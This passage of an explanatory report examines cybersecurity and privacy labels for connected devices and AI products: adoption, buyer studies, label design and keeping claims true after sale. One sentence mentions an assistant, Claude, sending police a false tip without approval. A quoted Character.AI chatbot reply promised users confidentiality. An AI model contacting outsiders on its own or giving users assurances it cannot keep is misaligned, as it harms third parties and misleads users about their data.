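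By mid-February 2026, 870 products had earned a Singapore label, according to *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026) from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. A few weeks later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore listed only 516 registered products. Labels typically last three years, so expired ones probably explain much of the gap. In early December, the agency's *CLS Full Product List* had 897 entries, including archived ones.

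These totals don't show how many makers joined by choice, because every Wi-Fi router sold in Singapore must reach at least Level 1. Of the ten latest labels on the March list and the ten latest on the December list, 19 went to routers or mesh Wi-Fi systems. Laboratories had tested only two of the 20 products, the two at Level 3 or above. The sample is small, and makers register products in batches (Asus accounts for 14 of the 20), but it suggests that many of the labels come from the compulsory part of the scheme.

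Singapore also accepts some other countries' checks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers* lists compliance with the UK's product security law as equivalent to Level 1 of Singapore's label, Germany's label to Level 2, and South Korea's basic certificate to Level 3. A similar arrangement with Japan took effect on 1 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels*.

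When one country recognizes another's label, makers don't have to pay for the same check twice, but recognition adds no new evidence. Singapore therefore sets a sensible limit. If a maker got its Singaporean label through recognition of another country's label, it can't use the Singaporean one to apply for a third country's. Otherwise a label could spread across several countries based on a single declaration.

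### Finland and Germany

According to The European's *Finland becomes the first European country to certify safe smart devices*, Finland was the first European country to certify smart devices and labelled only those that passed tests. It ended the scheme on 31 July 2025. EU security rules for radio devices took effect the next day, according to the consultancy Gofore (2025). An official at Traficom, the agency behind the label, had already acknowledged in Avnet Silica's *Cybersecurity Labeling in Finland* that an EU-wide approach might force the label to wind down. The EU rules probably did force the closure, though the dates alone can't prove it.

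Germany can label products quickly because it relies on declarations. Euro Security's *Transparent security and reliability* reports that the camera maker Axis received the label for 167 products. Singapore allows up to 15 working days for its Level 4 tests, so a team testing 167 products one at a time could need about ten years. Many of the cameras presumably share software, which would shorten the work, but a scheme that requires full tests will still label far fewer products.

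### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The United States chose to require stricter evidence than Germany does, and it has not yet labeled any products. The Biden administration announced its label, the Cyber Trust Mark, in July 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio devices, adopted the rules in March 2024. The FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) explains why it kept the scheme voluntary. The commission had reasoned that success would depend on a willing partnership with industry, and most commenters agreed. One trade association argued that the label had to be voluntary "to gain momentum".

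Under the rules, an accredited laboratory tests the product and one of several private certifiers decides whether it gets the mark. A lead certifier also recommends standards and test procedures to the FCC, which owns the scheme. In December 2024 the FCC made UL Solutions the lead certifier. UL Solutions also sells the AI privacy mark described earlier.

Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators* reports that the FCC paused the scheme six months later, in June 2025, over UL Solutions' part in a joint venture with a Chinese firm. The commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, looked into UL Solutions' connections to China, and the company withdrew effective 19 December 2025. The FCC's January 2026 notice seeking a replacement, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces 15-Business Day Filing Window* (2026), records the withdrawal but no finding against the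 company.

On 13 April 2026 the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance, a US non-profit that certifies connected devices, to replace UL Solutions as the scheme's leader. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026), staff were then still reviewing recommendations that UL Solutions had submitted before it left. UL Solutions' departure therefore explains only part of the delay. An AI scheme could name a deputy in advance to reduce the risk of going months without a leader if one organisation leaves.

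As of December 2026, no product carries the Cyber Trust Mark. The certifiers have only conditional approval, and they can't certify anything until they are accredited for the programme, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces 20-Business Day Filing Window* (2026). At the end of October, the security requirements, test methods and public registry were still unsettled, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*. Geller's *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (2026) reports that the commission was also seeking comments on the label's design. The comment period runs until 23 December.

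Shoppers may see the first marks by late 2027, more than four years after the announcement. In *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark*, Collins (2026) interviewed Grace Burkard, ioXt's director of operations, who said that laboratories would test a product's phone app and cloud services as well as the device. This is a strength because a secure camera does little to protect its video if anyone can log in to the server that stores it.

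However, the rules exclude outside components that the manufacturer doesn't control. An AI scheme couldn't copy that exclusion, because the outside company that supplies an app's model might be the one training on users' chats.

The FCC also declined to protect labelled manufacturers from lawsuits under state law. Wiley warns its readers, including manufacturers, to weigh the marketing benefit of the mark against the risk of making public statements about their security. Legal protection would probably attract more applicants, but it would also reduce what a dishonest manufacturer stands to lose, so the FCC's choice seems right even if it slows the scheme down.

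### What buyers will pay

People generally say they like these labels. In a Singapore survey cited in a presentation published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, 82 percent said a security label would factor into their decision to buy a smart device. Survey respondents don't have to give anything up to say this, so researchers have tried to find out what people would give up for a label.

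In 2020 Shane Johnson and colleagues published an experiment in which people in the UK chose between devices that differed in price, features and security label. Nobody bought anything, but the choices show how people trade a label against money. If a £10 price cut wins a device as many extra choices as a label does, the label is worth £10. Researchers estimate this with a statistical model that gives each feature a weight, so that

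willingness to pay = weight of the label ÷ weight of a £1 price cut

With invented weights of 0.6 and 0.03, the label would be worth £20.

Participants were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. They would usually pay most for premium features, but they valued two of the labels just as highly. The exception for labels implying weak security matters in a voluntary scheme with graded labels, because a maker whose product would get a bad grade can leave the label off.

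Philipp Morgner and colleagues tested a compulsory label that would close this gap. It must state how long the maker guarantees security updates, or that there is no guarantee. In a 2020 study of more than 1,400 people, the length of the guarantee accounted for 8 to 35 percent of the influence on their choices, depending on how risky they thought the type of product was. For the products they considered riskiest, it mattered about twice as much as other important features. A similar label for AI products would have to state "may train on your chats" wherever the seller couldn't promise otherwise.

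The weakness of both experiments is that participants weren't spending their own money. Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues addressed this in a 2023 study of 180 people recruited online, using an "incentive-compatible" design in which participants did best by revealing what a device was worth to them. Participants would pay significantly more for devices with better security and privacy. The largest premium was for cloud storage that didn't identify the user. The smallest was for a second login step in addition to a password, mainly because people found it a nuisance.

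This is encouraging for a no-training label, since the most valuable improvement concerned the data a company holds about its users. It also suggests that buyers will pay less for protection that makes a product harder to use, such as an assistant that asks before every change. Similarly, an earlier survey of 1,371 people by Emami-Naeini and colleagues found that people were more willing to buy a device if the company wouldn't keep or share their data, but that inconvenience put some people off options they considered safer.

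A dishonest seller could probably collect these premiums too, because participants had little reason to doubt the claims.

No published study appears to have compared a device's sales before and after it gained a security label. Singapore's router sales can't show whether having a label raises sales, because every router on sale there has one. Researchers could still compare sales of routers with different label levels, but a four-asterisk router may sell better because it is also faster or better advertised.

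### Are labelled devices more secure?

There is no good evidence that labelled devices suffer fewer successful attacks. Detected infections in Singapore rose by 142 percent in 2025, to 284,300, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA’s Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape*. This rise doesn't show that the label failed, because the agency attributes it partly to better detection and the figure doesn't separate labelled devices from others.

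The label should stop at least one kind of attack. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of devices, mostly by trying about 60 common combinations of username and password. A router with its own password would have resisted this. The absence of a universal default password is also easy to test, because a laboratory can buy several units and compare their passwords.

But Singapore's government doesn't consider Level 1 sufficient. In 2025 an international operation found that attackers had infected more than 2,700 devices in the country, including routers. MDDI wrote that the Level 1 requirements don't protect against more sophisticated attacks on encryption, authentication and stored data. Routers will have to meet Level 2 by the end of 2027, although Level 2 doesn't require independent testing either.

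Level 1 became compulsory for routers in 2021, so researchers could fairly compare the infection rates, at the same age, of models launched shortly before and after the deadline. Comparing labelled and unlabelled cameras would be less convincing, because careful makers are more likely to apply for a voluntary label. Such a label can still help shoppers by identifying the safer cameras, but a government that wants fewer attacks needs to know whether the label made any camera safer.

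### Legal minimums instead of labels

Some consumer advocates think governments should ban insecure devices rather than label the better ones. The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act of 2022, in force since April 2024, comes close to this. It bans universal default passwords and requires makers to explain how to report security problems and to state the minimum period they will provide updates for. Singapore treats these requirements as equivalent to its Level 1. But the UK rule on updates doesn't set a minimum length, so a maker can comply by announcing a very short period.

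The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, covering both hardware and software and requiring makers to fix flaws and provide security updates for as long as they must support a product. Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to Dittmar's *National legislation complementing CRA regulation adopted*. The BSI is adapting Germany's label to the new law, but its *Prepare for the Cyber Resilience Act with the IT Security Label* warns that the label can't guarantee full compliance.

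The best argument for a compulsory minimum standard is that it protects people who never look at labels, including people who didn't buy the product. Criminals use hijacked cameras to attack other people's websites, and the camera's owner may not notice. Even a well-informed buyer has little reason to pay extra to prevent these attacks.

Someone still has to check that products meet a legal minimum. In April 2026 a German manufacturers' association complained that the government had planned too few resources for enforcing the Cyber Resilience Act (Table.Media, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Honest manufacturers have a reason to want enforcement, because they lose sales to rivals that ignore the rules.

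The usual objection to a compulsory minimum is that shoppers can't tell a product that far exceeds it from one that barely complies. iTnews' *You meet the security standard. Shame no one can see it* uses this argument to promote the voluntary label that Australia is adding to its compulsory security standards for smart devices.

Singapore's router labels suggest that voluntary and compulsory levels can work together. Of the 19 routers and mesh systems among the newest entries, 17 had a level above the compulsory Level 1, although 14 of those came from Asus. One asterisk doesn't help shoppers choose between routers, because every router sold must have at least that, but they can still use the higher levels to compare products. The government can also try out a requirement as a voluntary level before making it law, as it is now doing with Level 2.

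The same division would suit AI products. Unapproved actions can harm people who never chose the assistant, such as the police who received Claude's false tip, so there is a good case for a legal minimum requiring approval before an assistant spends money or contacts strangers. Working offline mostly protects the user and makes the product less capable, so a voluntary label suits it better than a legal requirement. Training on chats falls in between. Although it mainly concerns the user, people also tell chatbots about the illnesses and divorces of friends and colleagues, who never see the label.

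## Testing the label on buyers

Even an AI label with strict rules and honest laboratory testing can do little good, because shoppers may ignore it or read too much into it. Since 2023, researchers have tested several labels for AI products on the public, but they mostly measured whether a label raises trust, not whether the trust is deserved.

### Do labels raise trust in AI products?

In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 people about AI systems that make important decisions, such as screening job applications, and trivial ones, such as recommending music. Labels significantly raised people's trust in both kinds of system and their willingness to use them, but the effect was larger when more was at stake. Interviews with 12 people suggested that labels ease worries about privacy better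 than worries about performance. That is mildly encouraging for a no-training label, though the sample was small.

A year later, *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reported nearly the opposite, finding in a preregistered online study that seals generally had no effect on trust. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal, but the researchers didn't choose who trusted the institution, so these participants may simply have been more trusting people. Participants wanted seals for verification more than any other kind, though they understood that kind least.

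*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest positive results, from three experiments. In the first, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that screens applicants with an AI system called MyJob. Half saw a "trustworthy AI" label and an explanation of it. All participants then rated statements such as "MyJob is competent" from 1 to 7. The second experiment added a more detailed label listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. The third tested the detailed label on a sample chosen to match the UK population, and added systems for university admissions, music and television series.

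*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) looked at what people would do as well as what they said. The study asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an advisor should invest. Each of four groups had a different advisor: an automated one with no information about checks, an automated one certified by the well-known German testing organisation TÜV, an automated one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, or a certified human.

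The table compares the effects on trust. The two teams used different rating scales, so the last column shows each change divided by the distance between the lowest and highest possible rating.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in trust with a label | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Almeida and colleagues, simple label | 128, recruited through social media and direct messages | +0.95 | +16% |
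| de Almeida and colleagues, simple label again | 232 in three groups, recruited the same way | +2.06 | +34% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, detailed label | The same 232 | +2.63 | +44% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, detailed label again | 846, matched to the UK population | +0.79 | +13% |
| Tausch and colleagues, certified advisor | 520 in four groups, from an online panel | −0.10 | −3% |
| Tausch and colleagues, verified advisor | The same 520 | −0.12 | −3% |

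The figures for de Almeida and colleagues cover only trust in a system's competence and reliability. Emotional trust, which they measured separately, also rose. The small falls in the robo-advisor study could easily be due to chance.

The same detailed label had more than three times as much effect on people recruited through social media as on the UK sample. The UK experiment also covered less important decisions, but the stakes made no significant difference to the label's effect, so those decisions can't explain the gap. More likely, people who answer a survey from someone in their own network pay closer attention, or guess what the researcher hopes to find. The UK figure is the best estimate of the three.

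The robo-advisor study is harder to interpret. Participants gave the verified advisor a median of €65,000, compared with €50,000 for the advisor without any checks. This gap is weak evidence of a large effect, because most people choose round numbers, so a few different choices can move the median a long way. The averages were €56,020 and €51,673, and the differences between the three automated advisors weren't statistically significant. Given how widely the sums varied, the true average effect of verification could plausibly be anything from €3,000 less to €12,000 more, so we can't distinguish a modest effect from none. The inheritance that participants were investing was also imaginary, and they might act differently with real money.

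Participants with the verified advisor felt they understood their advisor better than participants with the unchecked one did (3.30 against 2.95 out of 5). They had read that a proof existed but had not seen how the advisor chose investments. A label that makes people feel better informed than they are could stop them from reading the exceptions.

### Why the results conflict

One explanation is a "trust tipping point". Fischer and colleagues describe labels as having the most effect on products that people trust moderately, and less on products that people already trust or have written off. This may explain some of the conflict, but not all. Trust without a label was similar in the UK experiment (55 percent of the way up the scale) and the robo-advisor study (54 percent), but the label raised trust only in the UK experiment.

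The wording that participants saw may matter more. In the UK experiment, every unlabelled system carried the statement that it "has not received a certification label". Hardly any company would say this about a real product, and it probably lowered trust in the unlabelled systems and made the label look more effective. Tausch and colleagues told their comparison group nothing about checks. They also told participants that TÜV's certificate for the advisor, FinBot, "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". A label that states its limits may well raise trust less, and a scheme owner shouldn't count that as a failure.

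Some questions also nearly repeated the label. If a page calls an AI system trustworthy and the next page asks whether the system is reliable, a high rating partly shows that the participant read the label. The test would be harder with a label that says "no training on your chats", because participants would have to decide for themselves whether that makes the seller more trustworthy.

In interviews by Fischer and colleagues, the credibility of the labelling authority was one of the main influences on trust. A new AI label has no reputation, so its results are likely to be closer to those of Wischnewski and colleagues than to the most favourable ones.

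Most of these products were also hypothetical, so participants never applied for a job through MyJob or lost money with FinBot. The label may matter less when people use a product. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a company summary of an academic study with 644 participants, reports that certification at first raised trust in an AI system for identifying bacterial infestations and made people less vigilant. Both effects shrank after participants had used the system.

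That is reassuring for a label about accuracy, because users can notice mistakes and correct their first impression, but not for a no-training label, because users wouldn't notice a breach.

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) shows that a label can raise trust without any basis. A hundred German speakers rated smart fridges and voice assistants from invented brands. Some products had a traffic-light label, on which green meant high trustworthiness, yellow intermediate and red low. Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random, so a green fridge was no better than a red one. People still trusted green products more and were more willing to use them.

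The statistical evidence for this effect was very strong, partly because each participant rated 16 products and could easily see that the colours mattered. It was reasonable for participants to rely on the colours, because they had read that the colours showed how well a product met the expert group's seven criteria and had no reason to doubt it. A shopper who sees a false "never trains" badge likewise has little reason to doubt it.

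### What buyers read into an absence claim

None of these experiments appears to have tested a claim about what an AI product does not do. The closest evidence comes from "free-from" labels on food. These often produce a halo effect, in which buyers who see one good property assume the product has others that the label doesn't cover.

In 2015 Priven and colleagues tested whether the words "free from" alone would sway shoppers. They invented an ingredient, "MUI", and showed grocery shoppers in Massachusetts products labelled "MUI-free". About 22 percent chose such a product because they thought it was healthier, compared with 25 percent for "gluten-free".

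Most shoppers therefore weren't persuaded by the invented label. But a real label that does only three percentage points better than a meaningless one gives shoppers little information about their health. Those who chose the MUI-free food presumably reasoned that nobody would advertise the absence of something harmless. An AI company could exploit the same reasoning by inventing a technical-sounding process and promising not to use it.

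A larger study used real ingredients. In 2018 Hartmann and colleagues published a survey of 2,192 people in the UK, France, Poland and Sweden. EUFIC, a food information council, conducted the survey. According to its report *Consumer Attitudes towards ‘Free-From’ Labels* (2017), participants compared two pictures of the same product, one with a free-from label and one without, and generally judged the labelled product healthier. The effect was strongest for food labelled free of palm oil or genetically modified ingredients. The survey excluded people with an allergy or a diagnosed intolerance to gluten or lactose, who would have had a good reason to prefer some of the labels.

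Many participants knew little about palm oil. In the UK and Sweden, about 55 percent gave no answer or said they didn't know when asked what they associated with it. But UK participants saw the smallest health benefit in its absence, so ignorance alone doesn't produce the halo. French participants, who had stronger negative views of palm oil, saw the largest benefit.

There are two reasons to discount these results somewhat. People who are shown two identical jars and asked which is healthier may assume there is supposed to be a difference. The European Palm Oil Alliance, which benefits if "palm oil-free" labels look misleading, also paid for part of the study. BakeryandSnacks' *Free-from foods are seen as healthier* (2018) reports the researchers' statement that the alliance had no part in the analysis.

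The survey also asked participants to imagine buying a labelled product and then learning that it was no healthier. People in France and Poland were more likely than other participants to say they would feel deceived or ripped off. Few people in the UK and Sweden were surprised. A halo can therefore damage a label's reputation later, even if the label is accurate.

For an AI label, the most harmful halo would be one that makes a bad product look safe. In 2017 Song and Im found that "additive-free" claims improved the image of unhealthy foods more than that of healthy ones. If AI labels work similarly, "never trains on your data" could most improve the image of an assistant with poor security, whose users most need to be careful about what they type. The halo can also affect what people believe about specific facts. In 2019 Prada and colleagues reported that people thought foods with a gluten-free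 label had fewer calories, although removing gluten doesn't remove calories.

The layout of the label may reduce the problem. *Does sustainability marketing make people think food is healthier* (Palvarini, Stuckler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of sustainability labels on food. The labels often made people think the food was healthier, though less consistently when researchers asked about a particular nutrient instead of health in general. The effect also tended to be weaker when the packet gave other information. This supports printing "staff may read your chats" next to "no training on your chats", where it can keep buyers from inferring that nobody reads their chats. The labels studied did not make absence claims, so a scheme owner would still need to test the layout.

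One experiment found that putting "gluten-free" on foods that never contain gluten reduced people's confidence in such labels. Labelling a translation app as never making purchases might have the same effect, and could make shoppers more suspicious of the label on products where it is informative.

An absence claim can also make a product less attractive. *Opposing effects of sugar-free claims on perceived healthiness and sweetness* reports that such claims made food seem healthier but less sweet, and on balance reduced what people would pay. Buyers could likewise assume an assistant gives worse answers if it doesn't train on chats. They could easily be wrong, since its maker may have plenty of other data. The same assumption about a fully offline assistant would often be right, because it has to use a smaller model.

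### What buyers think of products without the label

A label can also reduce trust in products that don't have one, which is called a stigma effect. In 2009 Christopher Kanter, Kent Messer and Harry Kaiser published experiments on milk from cows that had not received the growth hormone rBST. After people saw this milk, they were willing to pay less for conventional milk, even though the conventional milk had not changed. US regulators had found no significant difference between milk from treated and untreated cows, so buyers worried about their health had little reason to pay less for conventional milk.

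De Almeida and colleagues found a similar effect for AI in their UK experiment, where participants rated two systems. Those who saw a label on one system rated the unlabelled one 3.92 out of 7 for competence and reliability, compared with 4.21 among those who saw no labels. The group that saw the label was also less willing to use the unlabelled system, by 0.29 points, but its emotional trust was not significantly lower. The loss was less than half as large as the labelled system's gain, but a new scheme would have many more unlabelled products than labelled ones.

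Both groups had read that the unlabelled system had no certificate, so that statement alone can't explain the difference between them. The statement may still have drawn attention to the contrast between the labelled and unlabelled systems. On a real download page, shoppers would have to notice the missing label themselves.

Labels don't always stigmatize the products that lack them. A 2019 experiment with over 1,300 subjects found that a "Not-GM" label on some produce did not stigmatize ordinary produce. Perhaps most shoppers had made up their minds about genetically modified food by then, whereas the milk label introduced many people to a hormone they had never heard of. If so, a no-training label would create the most stigma among people who didn't know that companies train on chats.

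In Pfeuffer's experiment, people rated unlabelled products about the same as products with a yellow label, even though the unlabelled products appeared among labelled ones, which made the missing label easy to notice. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer had earlier found the same pattern with labels for data security and privacy. Participants seem to have treated a missing label as a lack of information and assumed the product was average.

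Economic theory predicts that buyers will judge silence much more harshly. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why they should. Suppose that the sellers of the five assistants in the earlier example, worth $10, $12, $14, $16 and $18 to buyers, can each prove their product's value at no cost. If all five stay silent, buyers will pay the average, $14, so the seller of the $18 assistant does better by proving its value. The other four are then worth $13 on average, so the seller of the $16 assistant does better by proving its value too. The remaining three average $12, so the $14 seller does the same, and then the $12 seller. Only the seller of the $10 assistant gains nothing from proof, so buyers can work out that anyone who stays silent is selling that one.

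If buyers of AI products reasoned like this, a voluntary label would work almost as well as a compulsory one. But the argument holds only if proof is free and buyers know that every seller could supply it. Neither is true of a new label. A small company that keeps all its users' chats out of training may be unable to afford an audit, or may never have heard of the scheme.

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory in a laboratory game that met both conditions. One player saw a secret number and chose whether to show it to the other, but couldn't lie about it. The other player guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first earned more when the guess was high. According to the theory, the first player should reveal every number except the lowest.

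In practice, players showed high numbers and often hid lower ones. Many guessers weren't suspicious enough when a number was hidden, so players benefited from hiding low numbers. The players who hid numbers had predicted this fairly accurately. Guessers did better when they got repeated feedback on their mistakes.

AI buyers can't learn from feedback in this way, because they never find out whether an unlabelled assistant trained on their chats. A company that does train on them can therefore leave the label off and let buyers assume it is average. This is a good argument for the compulsory wording discussed earlier, which would make such a company print "may train on your chats".

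However, it would be a mistake to aim for as much stigma as possible, because how far trust in unlabelled products should fall depends on how many honest sellers have the label. In the earlier example of 100 assistants, the certifier labelled 36 of the 40 honest ones and 6 of the other 60, so only 7 percent of the unlabelled assistants kept the promise, and buyers would be right to distrust them. But if the scheme is new and only 10 honest sellers and 2 dishonest ones have the label, 30 of the 88 unlabelled assistants keep the promise. Trust should then fall only slightly, from 40 percent to 34. A scheme owner could publish the number of certified products so that buyers can judge how much to distrust a product without the label.

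### A test to run before launch

A scheme owner needs to know whether the label will lead buyers to trust the products that deserve it. This depends on the certifier as well as on buyers. Let a be the share of honest products that get the label, and b the share of dishonest products that get it. Let T be the share of buyers who trust a labelled product, and U the share who trust an unlabelled one. Average trust is then aT + (1 − a)U in honest products and bT + (1 − b)U in dishonest ones. The gap between the two is

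(a − b)(T − U)

The experiments on AI labels measured only T − U, the change in trust that a label produces. If 70 percent of buyers trust a labelled assistant and 30 percent trust an unlabelled one, the certifier in the example above (a = 0.9, b = 0.1) leads buyers to trust honest assistants more than dishonest ones by 32 percentage points. With a self-declared badge that 90 percent of both groups carry, the gap is zero, and a more persuasive badge wouldn't widen it. If the label raises trust by only 5 points, the gap is 4 points even with the same accurate certifier.

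Laboratory tests and audits can estimate a and b. To measure T and U, the scheme owner could build a small online shop and randomly assign visitors to different versions of one assistant's product page.

| What the visitor sees | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| No label, and no mention that one is missing | Ordinary trust in the product |
| A true label that links to a valid entry in the scheme's public register | The effect of the real mark |
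| A false label, identical to the true one but missing from the register | Whether visitors check |
| An empty label, such as "No lomic indexing", with "lomic" an invented word | The effect of any reassuring badge |
| A true label with the full definition printed beside it | Whether the short version promises too much |

The last version is useful because learning what a label means can weaken its halo effect. In a 2018 survey, people who read the official definitions of "natural" and "organic" became less interested in food with those labels. If visitors trust the assistant less after reading the full definition, the short mark led them to expect something the scheme doesn't check.

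After looking at the page, visitors would answer comprehension questions. May the company's staff ever read your chats? Does the assistant work without an internet connection? Are its answers more accurate than those of other assistants? For a no-training label that allows staff to investigate abuse, the right answer to the first question is yes, and the right answer to the others is that the label doesn't cover them.

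Visitors who saw no label should answer the same questions, because some people will hold false beliefs anyway. If 30 percent of these visitors think staff can never read their chats, and 55 percent of those who saw the label think so, the label has given a false belief to about 25 in every 100 people who saw it. In a test that asked only about trust, most of those 25 would count as successes.

Next, visitors would make a choice with real money. Each might receive $25 and choose between the test assistant for $20 a month and an unlabelled rival for $15, keeping the change. To save money, the scheme owner could carry out the choices of only one visitor in ten, picked by lottery, as long as everyone knows this beforehand. Visitors would then have a reason to choose what they want, which participants in the robo-advisor study lacked because their inheritance was imaginary.

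Nobody should type a medical question into an assistant because an experiment gave it a false label. The scheme owner can prevent this by telling buyers about the false label before they use the product, and by giving those who chose the falsely labelled assistant a certified one at the same price.

The test needs more people than most of the studies described here. Each group needs about 385 people to give the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share of visitors who choose the assistant. Five groups would need about 1,900 people, more than twice as many as in the largest experiment by de Almeida and colleagues. Detecting a rise of 5 points instead of 10 would take about four times as many people.

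Suppose that 30 percent of visitors trust the assistant with no label, 45 percent with the empty label, 68 percent with the false one and 70 percent with the true one. The true label raises trust by 40 points, but the empty label raises it by 15, and visitors trust the false label almost as much as the true one. Very few of them can have checked the register. The scheme itself would then have to keep copied labels off the market, for example by having app stores display the label directly from the register so that sellers can't paste it onto their own pages.

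The scheme owner should set the pass marks before seeing any results, because it will have spent months on the design and will want to launch. It might decide not to launch a label that gives more than 10 percent of visitors a false belief, or that raises trust by less than 10 points over the empty label. These limits are a matter of judgement, and a label on an assistant that handles medical questions should probably have stricter ones.

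The scheme owner should also question some of the buyers again after a month of use. If their trust has risen because the assistant writes good emails, they may now take the fact that they like it as proof that it doesn't train on their chats. A reminder inside the app of what the label covers might help, and the scheme owner could test this by showing the reminder to half of these buyers.

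## Keeping the claim true after sale

A box of gluten-free crackers stays the same after the factory seals it, but the seller of an AI assistant can change the software, the terms or the ownership of the company overnight, and the mark on the download page will look the same.

### How a true claim becomes false

Some of Amazon's Echo speakers had a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". With it on, the speaker transcribed speech on the device and sent Amazon only the text. Audacy's *Amazon is removing an Echo privacy setting* (2025) reports that Amazon emailed users in March 2025 to say the setting would end on March 28 because its new AI features needed the company's cloud servers. The change affected three models, according to The Washington Times (2025). Amazon moved their owners to a setting that deletes each recording after Alexa, the voice assistant, handles the request.

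A label reading "your voice recordings stay on this device" would have been true on 27 March and false the next day. The replacement setting is also harder to check, because the deletion happens on Amazon's computers. Amazon's email gave owners two weeks' notice, but Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* relays a report that it apparently went only to people who had already turned the original setting on. Someone who had bought the speaker because it offered that setting, but hadn't yet used it, might not have heard about the change.

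In August 2025 Anthropic changed its terms and began asking consumer users to allow training on their chats with Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classed this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, although Anthropic presents it as a choice. If users allow training, Anthropic keeps their chats for five years instead of 30 days. The longer period applies only to new or "resumed" chats. A user who asked about a diagnosis in June, allowed training in September and returned to the same chat in October could therefore bring the June messages under the longer period. A certifier who inspected Anthropic's training data in July could not have foreseen this change from the data.

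Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, went into bankruptcy in October 2026 and is about to change owners. The company had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). Some users received even stronger assurances from the chatbot itself. *Private chats could be part of this AI company’s bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026) quotes a reply that described the conversation as "a safe, confidential space".

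On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm less than three weeks old, had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million. Adult users' chat histories will move with the platform if the court approves the sale after a hearing on 7 and 8 December. The sale excludes under-18s' accounts and data. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) argues that the deal is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the new owner will run the service and users will want their old chats. That is a reasonable argument for moving the chats, but it doesn't settle what the new owner may do with them.

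The contract behind the firm's earlier $10 million bid placed almost no limits on the new owner. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI's privacy assurances would lapse when the sale closed, and that the buyer accepted no privacy rules for the period afterwards. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had asked for nine conditions on any buyer. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found none of them in the template for that contract. Forty-two attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, then objected to the sale. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), the court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review it. The judge may still impose conditions. Without them, users would be relying on the announcement's statement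 that the buyer is "committed" to high privacy standards.

### What keeps a label current, and what it costs

| Remedy | Change it deals with best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tie the label to a version | Software updates | More paperwork for every release |
| Set an expiry date | Changes that nobody reports | Repeated tests and fees |
| Re-test after major updates | Software updates | Slower releases |
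| Keep a live status page | Any change, once the scheme owner knows of it | Staff to keep it correct |
| Require notice of changes | New terms | Less freedom for the seller |
| Bind any buyer of the company | New owners | A lower sale price |

Naming a version on the label works well for an app that runs on a phone, since the tester and the buyer can both see the version number. But apps change often. If a seller releases an update every two weeks and a full test costs $20,000 (an invented figure), testing every version would cost $520,000 a year. If only three of the 26 updates could affect the claim, testing those would cost $60,000.

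If the seller alone decides which three, the label is back to self-declaration. The certifier could instead run a cheap automatic comparison on every version and order a full test when the comparison shows a new permission, a new tool for acting outside the chat, or new code from another company. A cloud assistant is harder to certify because the seller can change it without any visible version number. Its label should give the date of the last audit and the version of the terms the auditor read, and any change to the terms or to the list of companies that receive chats should count as a major update.

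An expiry date limits the damage from changes that go unnoticed. If a seller breaks its promise at a random moment and nobody notices until the renewal test, a three-year label, which is typical in Singapore's scheme for connected devices, will be false for 18 months on average. A one-year label would cut that to six months but require three times as many tests. Renewing on paperwork alone would be cheaper but would catch hardly any sellers who had broken their promise.

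The scheme owner should run the status page, which should show whether the label is valid, suspended or withdrawn, and why. Few buyers will check it a year after their purchase, so the page alone would mostly protect people who haven't bought the product yet. The app store should therefore also warn existing users when the status changes.

The company should have to notify every user before a change that breaks the label's promise, including users who never touched the relevant setting. Thirty days' notice seems reasonable, with an exception for urgent security fixes. Chats that the company collected under the old promise should stay under it, even if the user reopens them. Notice alone does little for someone who paid for a speaker that will no longer do what the label promised, so the company should also have to offer a refund or keep the old setting running.

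A change of ownership is the hardest case because the company that made the promise may no longer exist. A scheme owner can at least make the label lapse when the company changes hands, so the new owner has to apply again. To protect old chats as well, the company should put the promise in its privacy policy before any sale. If that policy prohibits transferring personal data, US bankruptcy law allows a sale of the data only if it is consistent with the policy or a court approves it after a privacy expert's review. A promise that appears only on the label might not trigger this protection.

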